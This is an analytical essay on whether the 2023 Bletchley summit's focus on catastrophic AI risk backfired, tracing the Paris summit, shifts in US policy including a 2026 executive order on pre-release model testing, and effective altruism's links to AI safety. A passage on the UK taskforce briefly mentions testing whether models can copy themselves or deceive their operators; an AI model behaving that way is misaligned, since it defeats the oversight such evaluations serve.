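In March 2024, four months after Bletchley, the government-appointed French Artificial Intelligence Commission gave Macron its report, *AI* (2024). That same month, Macron put the commission's co-chair Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, in charge of organising the Paris summit. The report's short list of aims for the summit matches the five eventual tracks almost one for one.

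| Aim for the summit, March 2024 (French Artificial Intelligence Commission) | Track in Paris, February 2025 (Neuillé) |
|---|---|
| Putting AI to work for the common good | Public-interest AI |
| Preparing the future of work | Future of work |
| Dynamic innovation and an open ecosystem | Innovation and culture |
| Safe and secure AI systems | Trust in AI |
| A World AI Organization | Global AI governance |

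The commission also wrote that "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed at Bletchley, which it called the London summit, while France had promoted a vision that recognised the risks but also emphasised the benefits. In its summary it rejected "horror scenarios" and denied that today's AI systems would end humanity.

This planning paper is the strongest evidence in the French record that the Bletchley framing provoked the turn, but it isn't conclusive. It shows that the people who shaped Paris defined their position partly by contrast with the British framing, but not that they held the position because of it. By their own account, France was already promoting that position at Bletchley, so the summit can hardly have created it. A planning paper that uses Bletchley only as a contrast is perhaps twice as likely if the backfire claim is true as if it is false, which would raise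 a reader's estimate that the claim is true from 30% to about 46%.

Surprisingly, the commission also objected that none of the existing international work was binding. It wanted the French summit to lay the foundations for a world organisation that would set compulsory standards for AI systems and for auditing them, which goes well beyond anything Sunak proposed. The summit produced nothing of the kind. So the French plan of early 2024 explains the summit's broad agenda, but not why the summit did so little about safety within it. Either later events or a government that never shared its commission's ambition must have weakened that part.

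Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote in July 2024 that France had already downgraded frontier risks. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) wrote that the French vision of openness and innovation seemed designed at least partly to oppose the "securitization" of AI by the United States and Britain. The commission suspected that talk of frontier risk helped large American companies by justifying barriers that kept newcomers out. It also objected to a US order requiring American computing providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models, which it saw as a way to slow rivals down and spy on them. The French were reacting to the framing, but not in the way critics usually describe. They worried less that Sunak had frightened people than that the rules he and the Americans favoured would benefit American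 firms.

Bouverot gave her own reasons in the same month, on a podcast by Washington AI Network (2024). Asked why "safety" had been dropped from the name, she said the word "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from taking the initiative. She explained "Action" by saying that, after two summits, "you're not just meeting to meet". She wanted to take stock of existing voluntary commitments but saw no need for more, and asked what a summit about red-teaming or frontier models would mean to ordinary citizens. She also wanted the conversation to include more people than "the happy few". She made all these criticisms of the Bletchley approach months before the American election. Still, not everyone saw the new name as hostile. Four days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, thanked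 Macron for emphasising action, though it later urged countries not to sign the statement.

### "Science fiction"

People who think Paris was a backlash usually quote Bouverot's opening speech. Transformer wrote that she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes milder words from her, that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". She had used the phrase the week before at a hearing with French parliamentarians, where the subject was public fear of AI in general. The minutes of that hearing, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), record her saying that people who try AI for themselves find a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks.

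But the critics' reading is fair on the whole. In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot had described the time of Bletchley as something of a science-fiction moment and said there was no evidence yet that AI could escape human control. According to Campos and Touzet, banners in the main hall also promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Such slogans are evidence that by 2025 the organisers found it useful to argue against the apocalyptic image of Bletchley, but they are poor evidence of why France chose its agenda, which was nearly a year old by then. In the same interview, Bouverot denied that France had led the change, saying that the global conversation had already moved on and the summit would reflect that.

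### From the civil-society letter to the Paris agenda

The Bletchley framing may also have contributed to the turn at Paris less directly. Two days before the 2023 summit, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity dominated by "narrow interests". PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* names the coordinators as the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The Open Rights Group's policy manager said that apocalyptic future risks were drawing attention away from errors and bias in systems that public bodies already used. The TUC's assistant general secretary said that unions had no proper representation at the summit, although AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired.

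Much of this reappeared in Paris, where work and AI in the public interest each had their own track. According to *AI Action Summit*, an encyclopedia article, Bouverot was consulting union representatives by July 2024, and on the first day of the summit the head of UNI Global Union, an international federation, warned that AI could become "yet another engine of inequality".

Nobody seems to have shown that the letter influenced the French, however, and they had their own reasons to take up these subjects. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission recalled that in 2020 France had co-founded the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose work included employment. The commission also devoted long passages to training and to negotiation with unions, which have considerable political weight in France. The letter and the Paris agenda seem to have separately expressed a view that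 was common before Bletchley. The signatories also had reason to be disappointed with Paris, because they had complained that businesses which profit from AI were setting Britain's agenda, and executives had the main stage at the summit. Attendees told Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* that there was no guarantee the public-interest aims would prevail over competing ones.

The letter does support a smaller criticism of the British government, that part of the hostility was a response to the guest list rather than to the warnings. Unions and campaigners would have had less reason to oppose the summit if they had been invited, and Sunak could have invited them without dropping frontier risk.

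### Mistral, Brussels and Trump

French industrial policy is the strongest rival explanation. Pouget notes that Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018. In June 2023, more than four months before Bletchley, the Paris start-up Mistral raised €105 million to build models that could compete with American ones. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's digital minister. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that he campaigned in 2023 for lighter European rules and warned that the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral".

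The French government then changed sides on the AI Act. In 2022 it had proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, and argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete. Bletchley fell near the end of this period, so timing alone can't rule out some influence. But Mistral, a national champion with a former minister among its founders, explains the reversal much better than a two-day British summit that Macron didn't attend. Mistral was building general-purpose models, so strict expectations about testing would have applied to it too. That also explains why the Paris summit neglected even the more practical parts of frontier safety, which a dislike of apocalyptic talk doesn't explain.

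Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also said that France wanted a third way between the Americans and the Chinese. Macron announced €109 billion of investment at the summit.

Resistance to European regulation was also growing outside France. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported that Macron told the summit Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The European Commission was withdrawing a proposed directive on AI liability. European politicians were worried about falling behind economically, and about laws they had begun to write years before Bletchley.

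Trump's election came too late to explain the summit's name or tracks. France had five working groups on the five themes from the summer of 2024, according to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. At the parliamentary hearing, a member of the far-right National Rally said the summit's talk of "efficient" AI governance resembled the name of Elon Musk's new department in Washington. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well over a fortnight earlier. The election does explain most of what the Americans did in Paris, including vice-president JD Vance's announcement that he had not come to talk about AI safety. It may also help explain why so little remained of the commission's plans for global standards, since such a scheme was unlikely to get far without American support. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that Paris was partly about adapting to political realities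 after the election, and admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast priorities were changing.

The remaining explanation is the host's ordinary wish to make its own mark. Macron wanted to present France as the AI leader of Europe, and repeating the Bletchley summit would have been a poor way to do that. The Bletchley framing partly shaped how France set itself apart, because Britain had chosen such a narrow subject that the obvious way to be different was to broaden it.

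### Seoul, Delhi and the meetings that Britain did not start

The Seoul summit, held only six months after Bletchley, shows very little sign that Bletchley's warnings by themselves repelled governments. South Korea left "safety" out of the title and added innovation and inclusion as themes, but the safety work went on: 16 companies made commitments, and ten countries and the EU pledged to set up safety institutes and link them, according to Torchio. France has since launched its own institute. The comparison with Paris is imperfect because Britain co-hosted Seoul and could protect its agenda. Still, Seoul showed that a host could widen the subject and keep frontier risk near the centre, an option France also had.

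Meetings that had nothing to do with the British series offer a better test. Kraus found that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI never uses the word "safety", although two years earlier the group had drawn up a code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and self-replicating models. At the Munich Security Conference the conversation also moved from risk to opportunity, and NATO adopted a plan to speed up the use of new technologies. Delegates at those meetings had no British safety agenda to rebel against, but like the delegates in Paris, they were dealing with a new American administration and increasingly feared losing an economic race.

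The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 did not make frontier safety the main subject again, but this is limited evidence that the Bletchley framing did lasting damage. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so the two summits are hardly independent, and it had its own interest in access to AI and its benefits. Some of Bletchley's strongest defenders also did not want Delhi to return to Bletchley's goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued right after Paris that trying to steer the Indian summit back to them would be a mistake, because it would mix up separate issues and set their advocates against each other. He preferred dedicated channels for frontier security, partly because a narrow focus would threaten American policy less.

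The Bletchley framing probably made the French rejection of catastrophic risk more open and more scornful than it would otherwise have been. This was a partial backfire, but a small one compared with everything else pushing the summit in the same direction. If Britain had put jobs and bias on the Bletchley agenda in 2023, Bouverot would have had less to broaden, "science fiction" would have been an odd slogan, and the scientific report might have been given a better room. But Macron would still have wanted investors and a chance to promote Mistral, and Trump would still have won. A Bletchley summit about national security, with no mention of extinction, might well have gone down worse in Paris, because the French already suspected that the security agenda was meant to protect American companies.

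## Did it help turn US policy against AI safety?

On the second day of the Paris summit, US vice-president JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. President Donald Trump had already repealed his predecessor's main order on AI, and four months after the summit his officials removed "safety" from the name of the American testing institute. If the British framing helped cause these changes, that harm would matter far more than anything France did, because most of the leading AI companies are American. But American politicians mostly gave other reasons for their actions. In June 2026 Trump also signed an order under which the government can test frontier models before release.

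### What Vance said in Paris

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. One of the 95 sentences in the full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), refers to the Bletchley summit. He called AI safety "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" and said he would talk about opportunity instead. He did not name Britain, Sunak, Biden or Kamala Harris, who had represented the United States at Bletchley. He then complained that people at "conferences like this" are often too cautious, presumably meaning Seoul and Paris as well as Bletchley.

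The timings in the transcript show where his attention went.

| Subject | Approximate time | What Vance criticised |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 summit's title | A few seconds | Talking about AI safety |
| Foreign rules for American companies | 1½ minutes | The EU's Digital Services Act and its data-protection law, the GDPR |
| Energy and industry | 2 minutes | Allies that lose their factories and reliable power, and "hand-wringing about safety" |
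| Incumbents, censorship and bias | 1½ minutes | Large companies that ask for regulation, and AI with a political slant |
| Authoritarian governments | 1¾ minutes | Surveillance, propaganda and subsidised technology |
| Workers | Nearly 2 minutes | The idea that AI will replace them |

Vance made his remark about hand-wringing over safety while arguing that AI needs electricity and chips. It was certainly dismissive of safety, but he was contrasting safety with building power plants and factories. He didn't discuss any particular safety policy, though people often quote the remark as if it were a verdict on Bletchley.

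His complaints about regulation were more specific and were aimed at the EU. Both EU laws he named predate the Bletchley summit, and neither deals mainly with frontier AI. His main objection to the Digital Services Act was that it restricts speech. He said that protecting a child from a predator online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation". Later he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias.

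The passage on incumbents is the part of Vance's speech that could most plausibly be read as a response to the British framing. Vance warned that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit. The French commission had already suspected that frontier-risk talk in general benefited incumbents. But Sunak had refused to rush into regulation, which gave incumbents little to exploit, and American executives were asking for regulation before Britain announced its summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023.

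Vance also left some room for safety work. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, hoped this was a sign of agreement between the parties. Vance compared AI to Lafayette's sabre, dangerous in the wrong hands, and said that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

Others linked the speech to Bletchley more firmly than Vance had. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a departure from earlier summits, and repeated *Wired*'s description of the Bletchley summit as a "doom-obsessed mess". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a much-needed change from the focus on safety in Britain and South Korea. These reactions show that by 2025 Bletchley had a bad reputation among some American supporters of light regulation, but not that it made anyone support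 light regulation who would otherwise have opposed it.

Reporters identified two other targets of Vance's speech. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, described it as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, while the *New York Times* report *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025) presented it as a deliberate break with the 2023 summit and Harris's speech there. Harris had been Trump's opponent in the election three months earlier, so Vance had an obvious reason to belittle an event she had attended. But Harris had qualified her support for the British agenda. In London she argued that officials should take present harms as seriously as catastrophic ones, and that a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health insurance would be an existential threat to him.

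### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. He required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. He also told agencies to deal with bias, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. The approaching summit may have affected the date, since his officials would have wanted something to show in Britain, but they could not have written such a long order in reaction to a summit that had not yet taken place. The White House was already working on AI risk and had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies that July.

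At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, Trump promised to cancel the order. He said he wanted to stop AI from being used to censor Americans, though the timing would also fit a reaction to the summit. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. It called the order dangerous because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and it supported AI development based on free speech instead. Neither Trump nor the platform mentioned Bletchley, and their case against the order didn't depend on it.

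Other conservatives had the same grievance. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) lists Biden's order as one of 57 "censorship initiatives" by his administration. The R Street Institute came closer to the complaint about alarmism, calling Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". But the fears it quoted were of algorithms that are "unsafe, ineffective, or biased" and threaten people's rights. Some of that language came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Biden's officials published in 2022, a year before Bletchley.

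Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other policies on unrelated subjects. He was cancelling so many policies at once that he hardly needed a separate reason for this one. He had also been promising to revoke it for over a year, on grounds unrelated to existential risk. Three days after revoking the order, he told his advisers to write an AI action plan.

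### The senator who named Britain

Some American opponents of AI safety did have Britain in mind. On 21 November 2024, about two weeks after the election, Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the attorney general to investigate foreign influence on US AI policy. He wanted to know whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The centre and AISI were holding a conference on frontier safety frameworks in San Francisco that week.

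In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz objected to several results of Britain's work in 2023. He complained that the US and British governments had agreed, without any instruction from Congress, to align their methods of evaluating AI, and that AISI was opening an office in San Francisco. He called AISI Britain's "AI regulator", although the British government had said in a document he cited that AISI was not a regulator.

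Cruz's case against AI safety, however, was not about extinction. He wrote that its advocates define risks to safety as "disinformation", "bias and underrepresentation" and "risks to the environment". His examples of hyperbole were Yoshua Bengio's warning about "epidemics of automated fake news" and a European commissioner's comparison of election disinformation to an atomic bomb. He thought the centre's interest in unemployment and inequality showed that its real aim was left-wing social policy. His office's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), added that copying European regulation would hurt the technology industry in Texas, his home state.

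Bletchley's critics usually say that it neglected present harms in favour of catastrophe. Cruz attacked British institutions because he thought their real concern was present harms. The summit's declaration gave him a little to object to, since it mentions both bias and disinformation, but the broader summit that most critics wanted would have given him much more.

The letter is therefore weak evidence that talk of catastrophe turned American policy against AI safety. It shows that British institutions had become a target, but Cruz would probably have written something similar even if Sunak had never mentioned extinction. If such a letter is 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a reader who thought the claim 30% likely should now think it about 34% likely.

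*Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, published on the blog From the New World the day after the speech, fits the critics' account better. It connects Britain with talk of "human extinction" and accuses the EU and the UK of trying to control American AI because they had failed to produce leading companies of their own. But it attributes the talk of extinction to a movement with rich American donors, and treats Britain as another place those donors had influenced. On that view, a different British summit would not have removed the main cause.

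### From Safety Institute to CAISI

Britain most plausibly affected the name of the American institute. Sunak announced his AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and six days later Harris, in London for the summit, announced an American one with the same name. The following March, according to the White House's *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she was still citing that visit as the time she had set out American policy. The institute thus started with a British-sounding name and a connection to Harris, whom Trump's supporters disliked. If Sunak had chosen a different name, Biden's officials might have done so too, although "safe" was already in the title of Biden's order.

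Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing Biden's officials of abusing the idea of security, not of exaggerating the danger of AI. This counts against the view that Britain could have kept American support by talking about security from the start.

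The US AI Safety Institute's name changed more than its work when it became CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would keep producing guidance, tests and evaluations, with more attention to commercial potential and a light touch on regulation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but also reports that he did not intend to abandon safety concerns. MRC Free Speech America complained that Trump had merely rebranded an institute he should have dismantled.

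Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute nearly four months before the US did. Richards cited the British change as evidence that other countries were also reframing the subject. Britain's decision to drop the word may have made it easier for the US to do the same, which is at least as plausible as the idea that Britain provoked the US change by using the word in the first place.

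In July 2025 Trump's administration published the AI Action Plan he had ordered in January, which followed the same pattern. It called for officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and recommended research on how to interpret and control AI systems. These measures were close to AISI's programme without its work on societal harms. The plan also said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules. It listed the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among those active in AI governance, but not the summits that Britain had started.

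### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reported that the model could find security flaws in almost all websites, and that other companies would soon have similar models and might be less careful. On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal.

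Officials disagreed about how far to go. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reported that one option was to put the review under the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence. Mythos was probably the main trigger but may not have been the only one. A source told Axios that a related plan for Pentagon-led safety tests had been under way before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

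Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June.

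The text of Executive Order 14409 is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a process with several steps:

1. Security and finance agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model they are working on qualifies.
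3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. Some accounts, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead describe them as a period before public release. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

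The order does not contain the word "safety" or any reference to biological weapons, loss of control or CAISI, although it gives the head of CAISI's parent agency a consultative role. Trump criticised the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" in the opening section and did not mention Britain.

Cameron described Biden's approach as voluntary too. Most of the testing was, but Biden had also imposed a legal duty to report, and Trump's order has no equivalent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out another weakness in October, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. No one had published criteria for choosing the trusted partners either.

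Even so, Semafor described the plan in May as "modeled after Britain's approach". If that is right, Trump's officials had borrowed from AISI only fifteen months after Vance's speech. Semafor was describing the plan before Trump weakened it, and AISI tests for a much wider range of dangers than hacking. But in Britain, too, the government sees models before release with the company's consent and has no power to stop the release.

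### The hidden framework and the G20

Trump had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, and they finished almost on time. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished but didn't describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to a second CBS News article (2026). Until it does, outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests are or how much AISI influenced them.

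Trump's advisers were also still arguing. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, which controls CAISI and chip exports, was competing for influence with the White House science office. A source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed the science office as "thinkers" without regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story fake news. One proposal, still undecided, was for an AI regulator like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed any new regulator because he thought enough laws already applied to AI.

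While this continued at home, the United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, opposed new AI oversight bodies abroad. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said it would press members not to set them up. Stan (2026) noted in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington was asking governments not to create institutions that could write AI rules, without proposing rules it preferred. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to that system.

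Stan compared the American position with Vance's speech in Paris, and the two were much the same. Trump's government objected to foreign institutions that might constrain American companies, even after it had accepted that somebody should test their models. But this objection is weak evidence that Bletchley influenced US policy, because Trump dislikes many international institutions. On his first day back in office he began to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, neither of which was connected to Sunak. The American position is still a problem for Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact.

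### A damaged word and a change of president

It is largely true that the word "safety" fell out of favor over these three years while testing survived. CAISI kept evaluating models, the Action Plan gave it frontier risks to study, and Trump later involved more powerful agencies. But what survived in the 2026 order is narrower than what Biden or Sunak had in mind, much of it is secret, and the duty to report is gone.

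American politicians, more than Britain, gave "AI safety" the meaning they objected to. Cruz compared concern about AI-generated misinformation with the arguments that he believed officials had used to censor Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic. The dispute over censorship was already several years old when Sunak gave his speech. Britain did make "AI safety" a more prominent phrase, and it gave the American institute a name that was easy to attack.

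The other reading is that US policy followed domestic politics and events, with little influence from Britain. This explains the timing much better. Biden's government worked comfortably with the British for more than a year after Bletchley. American policy changed when a new president took office, and changed again after Mythos. The British speeches and declaration of 2023 did not change, so they can't by themselves explain two shifts in opposite directions.

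Both readings can be true, and together they allow for at most a small backfire. Without the Bletchley summit, Biden would almost certainly still have issued his order and Trump would still have revoked it. A summit on jobs and bias would probably have made Republicans more hostile. If the summit had been about security alone, the American institute might have kept its name, but Lutnick's complaint about "the guise of national security" suggests even this is uncertain. Papers from Trump's transition team could still show that Bletchley mattered more to his advisers than they said in public, though nothing they did in 2025 requires that explanation.

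## Did it tie AI safety to the controversies over effective altruism?

Its links to effective altruism (EA) have let opponents of AI safety attack people as well as arguments. Some critics of Bletchley say the British government made this easier by appointing people with ties to EA and taking up the movement's most alarming concern just as the movement fell into disgrace. The appointments are on record, and the timing was unlucky. But critics had connected AI safety with EA before Sunak's ministers announced anything, and the 2026 campaign against EA in the United States had domestic causes.

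### What the movement believes, and why it pays for work on AI

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. The movement first focused on causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

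The movement's interest in AI comes from the same kind of calculation. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, credits its donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). That is about $4,100 per life. As a hypothetical comparison, if a $10 million grant for AI safety lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. "Longtermists", who give great weight to protecting future generations, would also count all the people who might live later, which makes the grant look better still. The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which nobody can measure, whereas a malaria charity can at least count the bed nets it distributes.

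Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many people who share EA's outlook also went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A bad November

The movement's reputation collapsed along with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's best-known supporter, and his charitable fund had paid for work on AI safety. A month later, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru linked the scandal to AI in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), which argued that EA was driving the research agenda in AI and speeding up a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

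A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Fifteen days later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within a week. Two of the directors who dismissed him had links to EA, and much of the press described the dismissal as a coup by people who feared AI, though the board had not given safety as its reason.

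Britain caused neither event. Gebru's article also appeared four months before Sunak announced his taskforce on AI models, so the British framing could at most have strengthened an existing association between AI safety and effective altruism.

### What journalists found in the taskforce

In September 2023 Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke titled *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, later cited it when arguing that worries about existential risk had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI.

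The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, looked into each member of the taskforce shortly before the summit. Its findings appeared in its own report and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

| Person | Post in 2023 | Ties reported by The Citizens and Byline Times |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Member of the advisory board | Advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to his then employer, OpenAI; sat on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from FTX's fund |
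| David Krueger | Researcher who helped to plan the research programme before the summit | About $2.3 million in grants from EA bodies; mentored for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service |
| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the advisory board | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board and Sunak's joint representative for the summit | His investment company raised money from two founders of DeepMind |

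The posts are public record, and The Citizens itemised Krueger's grants. But the report describes only Christiano and Krueger as effective altruists. The complaint about Clifford, and most of the complaint about Bengio, concerns the technology industry. Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million. The Citizens did not say this, and grants to academics usually pay for students, staff and computing.

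The Citizens concluded from these ties that the joint influence of large technology companies and EA explained why the summit would discuss far-off existential risks instead of immediate harms. It produced no advice, memo or decision showing this influence. At the crucial points it asked questions instead. It was fair to ask, for example, why ministers had chosen Krueger rather than researchers with a different outlook, but The Citizens didn't establish the answer.

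Neither publication printed a reply from any of the four men, and Byline Times reported that the science department did not respond to its questions. The government had already published its rules. A June government statement said that Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The Frontier AI Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy. Byline Times quoted that promise and reasonably asked what it meant in practice, since the published detail covered only Hogarth.

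The seven-member board included three security officials, one effective altruist, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. EA had a stronger presence among the taskforce's six outside partners, at least three of which had substantial EA money behind them. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had extensive funding from EA bodies. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to another partner, the Center for AI Safety, and more than $15 million to a third, the think tank RAND, for research on AI and biosecurity.

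One reason is probably that there were very few people to choose from. Hardly anyone in 2023 knew how to test whether a model could copy itself or deceive its operators. ARC Evals had already done such tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, and EA donors had funded this kind of work for years when few others would. A minister who wanted such tests within months would have ended up with some of the same people whatever he thought of EA. Sunak had more freedom in choosing the rest of the board, and appointing a well-known researcher on bias or labour would have made the story harder to write.

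Parts of the British press did tie AI safety to the controversies over effective altruism. Nearly two months after the summit, the contrarian magazine Spiked (2023) called politicians actors in a drama invented by followers of "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies", and wrote that money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had bought those ideologies respectability. This article is the clearest example of the harm critics have in mind, because it links the summit directly to Bankman-Fried. On the left, Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* quoted a Cabinet Office source who described a "revolving door" between EA-backed research centres and the civil service.

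### Washington had its own network

Americans could read about EA's role in AI policy in their own press before the UK's summit. On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023, Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity.

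Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico contrasted these replies with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

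The article also showed how the network might affect policy, which The Citizens had not shown for Britain. Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, had drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Critics thought licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Levine answered that rules on frontier models would burden those two companies and exempt smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which doesn't fit the theory that the company was behind the idea.

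This long Politico article has one sentence on Britain, which says that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. That is wrong about the taskforce's board and exaggerated, though with some basis, about its partners. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. Hogarth had found the same shortage in London.

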